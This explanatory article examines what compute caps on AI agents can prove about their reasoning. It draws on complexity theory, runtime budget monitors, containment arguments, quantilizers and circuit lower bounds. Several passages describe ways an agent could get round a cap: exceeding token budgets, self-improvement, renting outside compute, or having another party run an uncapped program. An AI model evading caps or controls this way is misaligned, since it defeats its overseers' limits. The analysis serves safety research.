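# What a Compute Cap Guarantees About an Agent's Reasoning

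## What a compute cap limits, and what would count as a guarantee

A compute cap is an enforced upper limit on the computation used either to build an AI agent or to run it. An agent here is a program that pursues a task over many actions, now usually with a language model. Writers on AI safety have discussed such caps since at least 2014, reasoning that an agent with little computation can work out only so much.

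How far that reasoning holds is partly a question for computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of how many steps it takes to solve a problem. A meter can count the steps an agent took, but showing that those steps were too few for some piece of reasoning requires a proof that covers every possible way of doing it, and few such proofs exist.

### Steps, programs and machines

A *step* is one basic operation of a machine, and a *machine model* describes the machine and specifies which operations are basic. Theorists mostly use the Turing machine, which has a tape of cells, a head positioned over one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. In one step, the head reads its cell, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell. People who measure AI computation usually count floating-point operations (FLOP) instead, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A *program* is a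 finite list of instructions for the machine, like the schoolbook method of long division, which works for any pair of numbers.

The number of steps a computation takes depends on the model of computation. An ordinary computer can fetch the millionth item in its memory in roughly one step, while a Turing machine has to move its head there one cell at a time.

*Input size* is the length of the input as written, which for a number is its count of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a binary number of just 60 digits exceeds the age of the universe in seconds. A program that looks for divisors by trying every smaller number is therefore impractical even on quite short inputs. By contrast, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two 60-digit binary numbers needs fewer than a hundred divisions.

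A program can take different numbers of steps on different inputs of the same size, and the *worst case* is the largest of these numbers. Loyola Marymount University's course notes *Complexity Theory* tabulate the steps of a small Turing machine that adds one to a binary number. On three-digit inputs, the machine takes 5 steps for 000 and 8 steps for 111, where it has to carry through every digit, so the worst case for size 3 is 8. For sizes 1 to 4 the worst cases are 4, 6, 8 and 10, which fits the formula $2n + 2$ for an input of $n$ digits.

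*Big-O notation* describes how such a formula grows, ignoring constant factors. A function $g(n)$ is $O(f(n))$ if there are constants $c$ and $n_0$ such that $g(n) < c \cdot f(n)$ for every $n \geq n_0$. The adding machine's $2n + 2$ is $O(n)$, because it stays below $3n$ from $n = 3$ onwards. But $n^3/1000$ is not $O(n^2)$, even though it is smaller than $n^2$ for every $n$ below 1,000. Because a cap is a fixed number of steps, finding out what fits under it requires actual step counts at the input sizes an agent will meet, not just a growth rate.

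### Limits on running, on speed and on training

A *runtime cap* limits the total steps an agent takes on a task. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a working version for language-model agents. Each agent gets a budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes, each of which takes computation to process), along with limits on calls to the model, elapsed time and money. A monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after every action and halts the agent once it has used up any of these budgets. The monitor does not depend on the agent's cooperation, which matters because models often overshoot a budget that is only stated in their instructions.

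A *rate limit* restricts steps per second. On its own, it does not limit the total number of steps, because an agent that runs for twice as long takes twice as many. For example, a system running at $10^{20}$ FLOP per second performs $10^{27}$ FLOP in a little under four months.

A *training cap* limits the steps used to produce the agent's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds. It doesn't limit how long the finished network runs or how many copies are run. An agent under a runtime cap can still have weights that took a lot of computation to produce, and it may then need very few steps for a task that would take another agent many.

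### The form of a guarantee

For any of these caps to guarantee something about what an agent can work out, an argument of the following form has to go through:

1. The agent takes at most T steps.
2. Every program that takes at most T steps fails at task X.
3. So the agent fails at X.

The argument is valid. It is attractive because, if both premises are true, the conclusion holds however intelligent the agent is. The agent is a program, so premise 2 applies to it.

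A meter can establish premise 1, with some care. Ye and Tan point out that the number of tokens a model call uses is known only after the call finishes, so a call can exceed the budget before the monitor intervenes. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when it was halted. T therefore has to include a margin for the largest single call. The meter also has to cover all the agent's computation, including any it rents elsewhere. These are engineering problems, and nothing suggests they can't be solved.

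Premise 2, by contrast, is about all programs, including ones that nobody has written. One program that does X within T steps would refute it, but no number of failed attempts can establish it. Measuring the agent more closely does not help either, because the premise is not about that agent in particular.

Finding a name in a list of 1,000,000 names shows the difference. Each comparison of two names counts as one step. If the list is in no particular order, the obvious program reads it from the top and may need 1,000,000 comparisons. If the list is alphabetical, a better program compares the wanted name with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. Twenty halvings reduce $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries to one, so this program needs only about 20 comparisons.

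Under a cap of 100 comparisons, reading from the top fails unless the name is among the first hundred, which happens in one case in 10,000. The halving program finishes with 80 comparisons to spare, and within the same cap it could search a list of about $10^{30}$ names. The cap therefore rules out the first program but not the search itself, though an observer who knew only of that program would have concluded that the search was impossible. The halving program relies on somebody having sorted the list in advance, and the cap does not count that work.

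Narrowing the task can make premise 2 true. Suppose X is finding a name in a list of a million entries whose order carries no information, with no index and no way to learn about an entry except by reading it. Then every program limited to 100 comparisons leaves at least 999,900 entries unread, and the name may be in any of them. This proof covers all programs because the task, as described, lets the agent get information only from comparisons. Most tasks that people worry about have no such restriction.

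We usually have no proof that a particular useful problem is hard. *Conditional Complexity Hardness* (2024) describes the state of the theory for circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose size is the number of gates. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions that map a string of bits to a yes or no require circuits of exponential size. But as of the 2024 paper, nobody had ruled out linear-size circuits for even one specific function in the class NP, roughly the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check.

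In practice, a cap may not make failure much more likely. Ye and Tan ran 70 programming problems twice, once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The limited agents used 90% fewer tokens on average (3,461 against 34,606) and solved 52.9% of the problems against 60.0%. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The limited agents' average use was far below their token budget, so the saving probably came mostly from the limit on rounds and from telling the agents what they had left.

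Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, builds the gap between budget and performance into a definition. Give two systems the same accessible knowledge and the same computational budget for proposing hypotheses. The more intelligent system is the one whose proposals do better when tested. Luuk then models an agent that tests hypotheses one at a time, at a fixed cost per test. With probability $\beta$ it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction $r$ is productive. Its chance of success per test is

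$$\beta + (1 - \beta)\,r.$$

If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, an agent with $\beta = 1$ succeeds on every test and an agent with $\beta = 0.1$ on about 11% of them. Under the same cap on tests, the better chooser gets about nine times as much done. If every hypothesis is productive, the two do equally well. The values of $\beta$ are stipulated, so the factor of nine is an illustration and tells us nothing about real systems. What carries over is that a limit on the number of tests leaves the quality of choice free to vary. (Luuk's own conclusion is about policy: he would restrict what agents may do and what they may know before trying to limit their intelligence.)

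### Who has proposed limiting computation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea as "stunting" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) quotes his definition, which begins "Constraints are imposed on the cognitive capabilities of the system". The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a summary of the chapter that lists slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data as examples.

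Bostrom did not expect much from stunting. A system stunted too little may still be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, and some other project will build the dangerous system a little later. He thought hardware limits might serve as an auxiliary measure during development, to slow a system's gains and let its makers test it at several levels of ability. *Superintelligence 13*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better. Bostrom's dilemma does not specify a number of steps that would separate too little stunting from too much, and it is hard to see where such a number would come from without a premise of type 2.

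Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, tried to set numerical limits that would keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, at or below the level of an average person. "Artificial stupidity" means deliberately limiting a system so that it matches human ability at a task. They would limit an AGI's operations per second, working memory and storage. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the system could then carry an offline copy of Wikipedia. For operations per second, they cite Bostrom's estimate that the human brain performs at most $10^{17}$. Because this is an upper bound, a cap set there could allow an AGI many more operations than a brain performs.

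They also identify a deeper problem, which is that evolution fitted the brain to particular tasks, so its methods are not guaranteed to be efficient as algorithms. An AGI with a better-organised design could do more than a person with fewer operations, so "restricting the number of operations alone is insufficient". They therefore propose specifying the system's structure and algorithms as well, and assume further software limits that stop it from rewriting itself or buying computing power online. In effect, they replace "every program" in premise 2 with "this design". That makes the premise easier to defend, but only while the agent keeps to the design. They concede that preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and that such a heavily constrained system may not be generally intelligent.

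The most detailed of these proposals comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for hard caps on both training and operation that "prevent AI both from being too powerful and operating too quickly". The essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, sets the starting values. The first cap limits the total computation that goes into any output of a model, including training, to $10^{27}$ FLOP, which was more than any system had used when Aguirre wrote. The second limits speed to $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, which by his conversion is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running a model. That speed is a thousand times the brain estimate that Trazzi and Yampolskiy take from Bostrom, if the two kinds of operation are comparable, so Aguirre is not trying to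 hold machines to human level.

He relies mainly on hardware for enforcement. Chips could carry a licence for a set amount of computation and stop when it runs out, unless a regulator renews it. Restrictions on which chips may connect to each other could limit the speed of a cluster. These measures, together with a method of accounting for the operations behind each output, support premise 1.

He says the hard caps can "likely" prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability, but may still permit some powerful and dangerous systems. He thinks a cap is unlikely to stop AGI capable of serious disruption unless the limit is quite low, and he wants legal liability and safety regulation to deal with such AGI. He describes compute as "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk".

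In place of premise 2, Aguirre's argument uses the observation that people at present know of only one way to make powerful general AI, and that it takes enormous computations. This is a claim about known programs, which may be good enough for policy over a few years but is weaker than a claim about all programs. Aguirre also notes that if algorithms for the most capable systems improved as fast as those for image recognition, which came to need 2.5 times less computation each year, the cap "would not be a useful one for very long". The example implementation in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* therefore lets an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve.

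## What a step limit guarantees without unproved assumptions

Some conclusions hold for every program limited to T steps, because they follow from the definition of a step. A Turing machine reads one cell and writes one cell per step, so in T steps an agent running on one reads and writes at most T symbols each and visits at most T cells. On a machine with k tapes, these limits are k times as large. If each call to something outside the machine takes at least one step, the agent also makes at most T such calls.

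For some tasks this is enough to prove premise 2. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. Changing any one digit changes the right answer, so a program that leaves a digit unread must be wrong on some string. No program limited to T steps can therefore be right on every string longer than T digits. A similar proof works for tasks with long outputs. A set of 100 items has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets, so no agent can list them all in $10^{20}$ steps.

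But most of the reasoning that people worry about has short inputs and outputs. A plan or a piece of malicious software fits into a few million symbols. The limit on reading is also very loose at $T = 10^{20}$. An agent could read a hundred million books of a million characters each, or $10^{14}$ symbols in total, a million times over. The limit on calls is weaker still, since it doesn't restrict how much computation goes into each reply. An agent with 1,000 steps can send a question to another computer that spends $10^{20}$ steps on it, and a one-symbol answer may be all the agent needs.

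### Memory

A computation that takes $T$ steps needs at most about $T$ cells of memory, and often far fewer. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proved that anything a multitape Turing machine can compute in $T$ steps can be computed using about $\sqrt{T \log T}$ cells, provided $T$ is at least the input length. For $T = 10^{20}$, that is roughly $8 \times 10^{10}$ cells, ignoring a constant factor. The best earlier bound, from Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant in the 1970s, was $T/\log T$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ cells.

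The proof cuts the run into blocks of b steps and the tapes into blocks of b cells. What happens in one block of steps depends on only a few earlier ones: the block just before it, and whichever blocks last touched the same stretches of tape. The final answer therefore sits at the root of a tree of dependencies about T/b levels high, with about b symbols at each node. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores intermediate results at every level, which takes $b \times T/b = T$ cells and saves nothing. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that reuses the same b cells at every level and adds only about $\log b$ cells per level. The total is then

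$$b + \frac{T}{b}\log b,$$

which is smallest when b is around $\sqrt{T \log T}$.

This method saves memory but takes far more steps, because it keeps recomputing results it has overwritten. The work at a single node is exponential in b. Nobody would run an agent this way, so the theorem does not predict how much memory an agent with T steps will use. It matters more for proposals to limit memory. The 10-gigabyte storage limit that Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested is $8 \times 10^{10}$ bits. Ignoring constant factors, that is enough memory for anything a program can work out in $10^{20}$ steps, if there is no time limit.

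A memory limit implies only a very weak limit on steps. A machine with s bits of storage in total has at most $2^s$ possible states. A deterministic machine that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever, so any run that finishes does so within $2^s$ steps. Even 100 bits allow about $10^{30}$ steps, which is ten billion times the step cap in these examples.

Williams's 2025 paper extends the theorem to machines that jump to any memory address in one step, as ordinary computers do, only when the pattern of jumps is easy to calculate in advance. *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (Williams, 2026) announces results with Danil Sibgatullin that go beyond multitape machines. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (Ben Daniel, 2026) proves a smaller saving, to about $T/\sqrt{\log T}$ cells, for programs that use true randomness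 and for quantum computers. At $T = 10^{20}$, this saving divides the memory by about eight. An agent that gets its random numbers from a short seed, as most software does, counts as deterministic.

Williams writes that complexity theorists seem to have believed for decades that a saving this large was impossible, and that some had derived other results from that assumption. A safety argument that relied on the same assumption would have seemed reasonable until 2025.

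### Running a capped program to see what it does

In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. Suppose there were such a program, H. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs "runs forever", so H is wrong about D.

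*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses this result to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence. Containment, as the paper defines it, requires a checker that can tell for any program and input whether running it will harm people. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that first runs P on x in isolation and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The new program does harm exactly when P halts on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

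The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is valid, but only for arbitrary programs, a restriction that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also points out. Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted classes of programs, which engineers can sometimes verify, as in train scheduling, but thought them irrelevant because a superintelligence would be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input.

An agent under a cap can't do that, since some simulations take more than T steps. The new program in the proof now has T steps in total, so it either reaches the harmful instruction within T steps or never does. Running a copy in isolation for T steps shows which. This takes about T steps, plus some overhead for the simulation.

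Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with tiny Turing machines that run for a very long time before they halt. When they wrote, the record for a machine with six states was over $10^{36534}$ steps. No one could have watched this machine long enough to see it halt, but anyone who can watch it for $10^{20}$ steps can find out whether it halts within that limit.

Watching a capped run is only useful if the observer can recognise harm. In the proof, harm is one explicit instruction, but a real agent produces messages and commands. An isolated run shows these outputs but not what they would lead to. The agent could spend its T steps writing another program and asking somebody to run it with no cap. Whether that program ever does harm is again undecidable.

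### Checking every possible input

Running a capped agent once shows what it does on one input. Questions about what it would do on every input are also decidable, because an agent with T steps reads at most T symbols, which leaves finitely many cases to run. But there are $2^n$ inputs of n bits, and running them all takes about $2^n \times T$ steps. For 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, that means roughly $2 \times 10^{90}$ runs, so this method is infeasible for all but the shortest inputs.

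People can sometimes do better than trying every possibility for a particular program by proving something about its code. There is also a faster method that works for all programs. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, proved that $2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$ steps are enough to determine whether any sequence of choices leads a machine to accept within $t$ steps. Trying every sequence takes $2^{O(t)}$ steps. An inspector can apply this result by treating unknown input bits as the choices and any behaviour they want to detect as "accept". At $t = 10^{20}$, the faster method reduces the exponent from $10^{20}$ to about $10^{19}$, ignoring constants, which makes no practical difference.

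Their proof builds on a discovery from October 2026 that is also relevant to any argument that assumes a problem is hard. The problem 3-SAT asks whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. The obvious method tries all $2^n$ settings. Since 1999, theorists had derived lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every method takes exponential time in n. Then internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute it. According to *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's model found the core algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

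Any guarantee that relied on ETH lost its support at that point. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes going back to a weaker conjecture from 1990, which is also unproved. ETH was false as a statement about how running time grows, but the practical effect is small so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That covers anything a computer could store, so the algorithm saves no steps on the inputs an agent will meet.

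### Search when a test is the only source of information

For one kind of problem, a step limit bounds the agent's chance of success without relying on any conjecture. Suppose exactly one of N candidates is right, all are equally likely, and testing a candidate reveals only whether it is right. Each test takes at least one step, so an agent limited to T steps can make at most T tests.

As long as the tests fail, every result is the same "no". For a deterministic agent, this fixes the order in which it tests candidates until its first success. At most T candidates come up in that order, and the right one is among them with probability at most

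$$\frac{T}{N}.$$

An agent that makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic agents, so its chance is an average of numbers no larger than T/N. (If it may also guess an untested candidate at the end, the bound is (T + 1)/N.)

If an agent must find the one correct candidate among $N = 10^{30}$ equally likely ones and can test at most $T = 10^{20}$, its chance of success is at most $10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion. This holds however intelligent the agent is, even if thinking between tests uses no steps. If the candidates are not equally likely, the bound becomes the combined probability of the $T$ most likely candidates, which may be close to 1. For example, people often choose common passwords, so a short list of them has a much higher chance of success than $T/N$.

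Quantum computers get a different bound. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, analysed the same search. A quantum computer can start with a combination of all N candidates, each with a weight of $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the probability of observing a candidate is the square of its weight. Testing the whole combination at once flips the sign of the right candidate's weight, which moves the machine's overall state by a distance of $2/\sqrt{N}$. With suitable operations in between, k tests move it by about $2k/\sqrt{N}$. Because probabilities are squares, the chance of success grows as

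$$\frac{4k^2}{N}$$

while k is small. Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum method does substantially better.

For $T = 10^{20}$ and $N = 10^{30}$, the formula gives $4 \times 10^{10}$, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability. A quantum computer needs only around $10^{15}$ tests to find the right candidate, and the cap allows a hundred thousand times that many. To keep its chance of success to one in ten billion, $N$ would have to be about $4 \times 10^{50}$.

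Both bounds depend on the agent learning nothing except through tests. Consider a lock with 30 wheels of ten digits each, which has $10^{30}$ combinations. If the lock only opens or stays shut, the bound of one in ten billion applies. If a badly made lock clicks whenever a single wheel is in the right position, the agent can set the wheels one at a time and needs at most 300 tries. If it can see the mechanism, it may not need to try anything. (A secret encryption key looks like a combination of this kind, but an attacker can study the cipher.)

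Bennett and colleagues were careful to say that their result rules out only black-box methods for NP problems. The theorem of Strassle and Subercaseaux shows that the distinction matters. The theorem holds for actual machines, but it would be false if part of the machine were replaced with a random black box, because the search would then take exponential time.

Their method builds circuits from the machine's rules, so it can't be used on a black box. It cuts the run into blocks of b steps, much as Williams does, and goes through every pattern the tape heads might follow between blocks. For each pattern, it writes one small circuit per block to check that the block's start and end fit the rules. It then gives the resulting conditions to the new algorithm for problems like 3-SAT.

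### Choosing the best of N samples

An agent may also search by *best-of-N* selection, which means generating N outputs independently from a known source and keeping the one that scores highest. The source is called the *base distribution*, and an example is a language model answering a fixed prompt. If each sample takes c steps, a runtime cap of T steps limits N to T/c.

Let p be the probability that a single sample has some outcome, such as containing working instructions for a weapon. The agent can only choose such an output if at least one of the N samples has that outcome. The probability of this is $1 - (1-p)^N$, a formula that also appears in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). It can't exceed the sum of the N separate probabilities, so

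$$P(\text{the agent chooses the outcome}) \leq Np.$$

With $p = 10^{-9}$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the chance is at most $10^{-6}$. The proof doesn't use the scoring rule, so the bound holds even if the rule's design is brilliant or malicious, or if it takes unlimited computation.

Best-of-N selection multiplies an output's probability by the full factor N only if that output has the highest possible score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the factor as $N F^{N-1}$ when there are no ties, where F is the share of base samples that score no higher. Under best-of-1,000, a top-scoring output (F = 1) becomes 1,000 times as likely, while the probability of a median output (F = 1/2) falls almost to zero.

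A quantilizer limits selection more directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and then picks at random from the top fraction q. Restricting a distribution to a part with total probability q multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q, so an outcome of base probability p gets at most

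$$\frac{p}{q}.$$

With q = 0.001 and $p = 10^{-9}$, the bound p/q is again $10^{-6}$. The same factor of 1/q limits expected harm, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as sampling actions from the base distribution.

A quantilizer with q = 1/N therefore has the same worst-case factor as best-of-N and does slightly better on average. At N = 1,000, its choice outranks 99.95% of the base distribution on average, against 99.90% for best-of-N. This fits Taylor's proof that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. But the quantilizer moves further from the base distribution overall. A common measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the factor by which selection changed the probability of the chosen output. For the quantilizer it is $\ln 1{,}000$, about 6.9. For best-of-N, *Information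 Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, about 5.9.

Using either bound requires knowing p, which is hard to estimate when it is tiny. If a million samples contain no bad outcome, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about $3 \times 10^{-6}$, which gives best-of-1,000 a bound of 0.003. Confirming $p = 10^{-9}$ by sampling would take billions of samples. The risk also adds up over tasks, so a one-in-a-million bound per task guarantees nothing over a million tasks.

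The way an agent divides up its samples matters even more. Suppose a plan has ten stages. If the agent draws 10,000 complete plans and keeps the best, the probability of any plan rises by a factor of at most 10,000. If it draws 1,000 options at each stage and keeps the best before moving on, it samples only as many stages as 1,000 complete plans contain, but the probability of a plan can rise by a factor of up to 1,000 per stage, or $10^{30}$ overall. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, and notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of base distribution.

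A step limit doesn't force an agent to spend its steps on sampling. Suppose the task is to multiply 12,345 by 67,890, which gives 838,102,050, and the base distribution is uniform over nine-digit strings. Each string has probability $10^{-9}$, so the best of 1,000 samples is correct with probability at most $10^{-6}$. Schoolbook multiplication always gives the correct answer, using 25 one-digit multiplications and some additions.

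To use the Np or p/q bound for a real agent, its developers would need an outer program that restricts it to drawing samples from the base distribution and selecting among them. They would also need to measure p under the conditions in which the agent runs. If each sample comes from a language model that reasons at length before answering, developers can learn little from a value of p measured on quick answers, because the reasoning may have made the rare outcome common before any selection.

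## Problems proved to need more steps than a cap allows

Complexity theorists have proved that some problems with short inputs need more steps than any realistic cap allows. These proofs establish premise 2 for every program, however the agent gets its information. They build on the idea behind the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. That idea has worked mainly for problems whose inputs can describe other computations.

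### More time always solves a new problem

The *time hierarchy theorem*, which goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, implies that for any reasonable limit on steps, there is a problem that no program solves within the limit but that some program solves with slightly more. The proof constructs the problem. For a fixed cap of T steps, it goes as follows:

1. Write a program D whose input is the text of any program P.
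2. D runs P on P's own text for up to T steps.
3. If P answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no". Otherwise D answers "yes".
4. Take any program Q that always answers "yes" or "no" within T steps. Given the text of Q, D answers the opposite of what Q answers, so Q does not solve the problem that D solves.

Theorists call this *diagonalisation*. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, D reverses the answers on the diagonal, so its row differs from that of every program that finishes within T steps.

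D always finishes, because it stops simulating P after T steps. D itself takes more than T steps, since simulating a program adds overhead. On multitape Turing machines, a standard simulation multiplies the number of steps by a constant that depends on P and by about log T, which is 66 for $T = 10^{20}$.

The result is unconditional and holds however intelligent Q is. But the problem is contrived. It amounts to predicting what every program limited to T steps will do when given its own text, and the proof shows Q to be wrong on only one input, Q's own text.

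In 1966 Manuel Blum proved a similar result about a more natural question: whether a given program halts within a certain time. Any program that answers this question correctly must, on infinitely many inputs, take at least that much time itself. So an inspector who wants to see what a capped agent does in T steps has no method that works for all programs and is always much faster than running a copy of the agent.

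In 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer extended the approach to problems that mathematicians already studied. Suppose every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated quickly into instances of a problem X. A fast program for X would solve all of them quickly, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem. So X must need exponential time. Theorists have since used this argument for many problems in logic and game theory.

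The resulting bounds usually have the form "at least $c^n$ steps on infinitely many inputs", where $c$ is some constant above 1. If $c$ is 1.001, then $c^n$ exceeds $10^{20}$ only for inputs longer than about 46,000 symbols. To apply such a bound to a fixed cap, we need to know the input size at which the bound takes effect.

### A logic problem too large for the universe

In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, Stockmeyer and Meyer proved a lower bound on the circuit size needed to solve one problem. The result first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis and was published in a journal in 2002.

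The problem is to decide whether a sentence in the logic WS1S (the "weak monadic second-order theory of one successor") is true. Its sentences are about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and about finite sets of them. They combine statements of the form "y = x + 1" or "x belongs to the set S" using "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". For example, "for every set S there is a number that is not in S" is true because the sets are finite. "There is a set that contains 0 and, for each x in it, also contains x + 1" is false because such a set would be infinite.

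By 1961 logicians had shown that WS1S is *decidable*, meaning that some program correctly decides every sentence. Stockmeyer and Meyer used a version with a few standard abbreviations and an alphabet of 63 symbols. They proved that any circuit that correctly decides all sentences of at most 610 symbols has more than

$$10^{125}$$

gates. A sentence of 610 symbols is about as long as 100 words of English. Taking the radius of the universe as 20 billion light years, they calculated that it could hold at most $10^{125}$ protons, even packed tightly.

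The theorem bounds the number of gates rather than running time because a machine could have the answers for any finite set of inputs built in and find the right one as it reads the sentence. A circuit needs gates to store those answers, so the circuit's size includes them. The theorem therefore applies to an agent regardless of how much training or stored knowledge it has.

To apply the theorem to a physical agent, consider a machine with s gates, including its memory, that runs for T ticks of its clock. Making one copy of the machine for each tick, and wiring each copy to the next, gives a circuit with $s \times T$ gates that produces the same answers. So the machine can decide all the sentences only if

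$$s \times T > 10^{125}.$$

With $T = 10^{20}$, it would need more than $10^{105}$ gates, but the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even a machine that used every atom as a gate would need $10^{45}$ ticks. At a billion ticks per second, that would take $10^{36}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Premise 2 is therefore true of this task for any cap anyone might set.

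Random choices hardly help. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit with access to random bits still needs more than $10^{125}$ gates to decide each sentence of up to 614 symbols correctly with probability at least 2/3. We could run about 70,000 copies of such a circuit with independent random bits and take a majority vote. The vote is so reliable that at least one fixed choice of the random bits gives the right answer on every sentence. Fixing those bits produces an ordinary circuit about 70,000 times as large, which must have more than $10^{130}$ gates because any ordinary circuit for sentences of 614 symbols does.

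There is no such figure for quantum computers. Stockmeyer and Meyer noted that the size of a quantum circuit for this problem must also grow exponentially, and they expected a similar numerical bound to hold for sentences of a few thousand symbols, but they did not work one out.

The proof combines diagonalisation with counting. There are more functions that map 430 bits to a yes or no than there are circuits with $2^{420}$ NAND gates, a simple type of logic gate, so some of these functions need larger circuits. F is the first function, in a fixed order, that needs a larger circuit. For any 430-bit input x, Stockmeyer and Meyer could write "F answers yes on x" as a WS1S sentence of at most 610 symbols, about 130 of which specify x. A circuit that decides such sentences can therefore compute F, with a small extra circuit that inserts x into the sentence. The deciding circuit must then be nearly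 as large as the smallest circuit for F, and their calculation shows that it needs more than $2^{417}$ gates.

The theorem itself guarantees only that every smaller circuit makes at least one mistake. But if a circuit is wrong on only a few sentences, we can fix it by adding a table of corrections, which makes it only slightly larger. So a circuit with fewer than $10^{124}$ gates must be wrong on more than $10^{121}$ sentences of 610 symbols. This is still a tiny fraction of all such sentences. Stockmeyer and Meyer did not know whether any constant fraction has to be hard, and called the question "wide open". The theorem doesn't rule out a small agent that is right about nearly every sentence anyone would want to check.

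### Most functions are hard, but we can't prove it for the ones we care about

Shannon's 1949 counting argument applies to functions in general. There are $2^n$ strings of n bits, and a function can output yes or no for each, so there are $2^{2^n}$ functions. For n = 1,000, that is about $2^{10^{301}}$.

Now count the circuits with $10^{297}$ gates. To describe one gate, we specify which of 16 operations it performs and which two earlier wires it reads, which takes fewer than 2,000 bits. The whole circuit therefore takes fewer than $2 \times 10^{300}$ bits to describe, and there are at most $2^{2 \times 10^{300}}$ such circuits. Each computes one function, so they cover a vanishingly small share of the total. A more careful count shows that almost every function on n bits needs about

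$$\frac{2^n}{n}$$

gates, or roughly $10^{298}$ for n = 1,000. In 1958 Oleg Lupanov showed that no function needs much more than this.

An agent limited to $10^{20}$ gates could therefore compute almost none of the functions on 1,000 bits. But almost all of these functions have no description shorter than a full table of their answers, and nobody would ask an agent to compute one. The tasks people care about have short descriptions, and the counting argument doesn't show that any of them is hard.

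For specific functions in NP, the best bound with a known constant is far smaller than the bound for a typical function. Li and Yang (2021) proved that affine dispersers need at least $3.1n - o(n)$ gates, where $o(n)$ is a correction that becomes negligible relative to $n$ as $n$ grows. An affine disperser is a function that outputs both 0 and 1 on every sufficiently large set of inputs defined by linear equations over bits. Ignoring the correction, the bound for $n = 1{,}000$ is 3,100 gates, compared with $10^{298}$ for a typical function. A cap of $10^{20}$ gates is about $3 \times 10^{16}$ times larger than 3,100, so the theorem gives no reason to think that an agent under this cap would fail.

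Progress on this constant has been slow. Norbert Blum proved a bound of about 3n in 1984, and it stood until a 2016 paper raised the constant to $3 + 1/86$. The method, gate elimination, fixes the value of one input at a time and counts the gates that become redundant. Li and Yang raised the constant to 3.1 with a more elaborate case analysis.

In November 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved the first lower bound that grows faster than any constant times n for a specific function in NP. The function is *element distinctness*, which asks whether all the numbers in a list are different. The bound was a step in a paper about multiplying matrices, and OpenAI did not draw attention to the result. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it when they read the paper.

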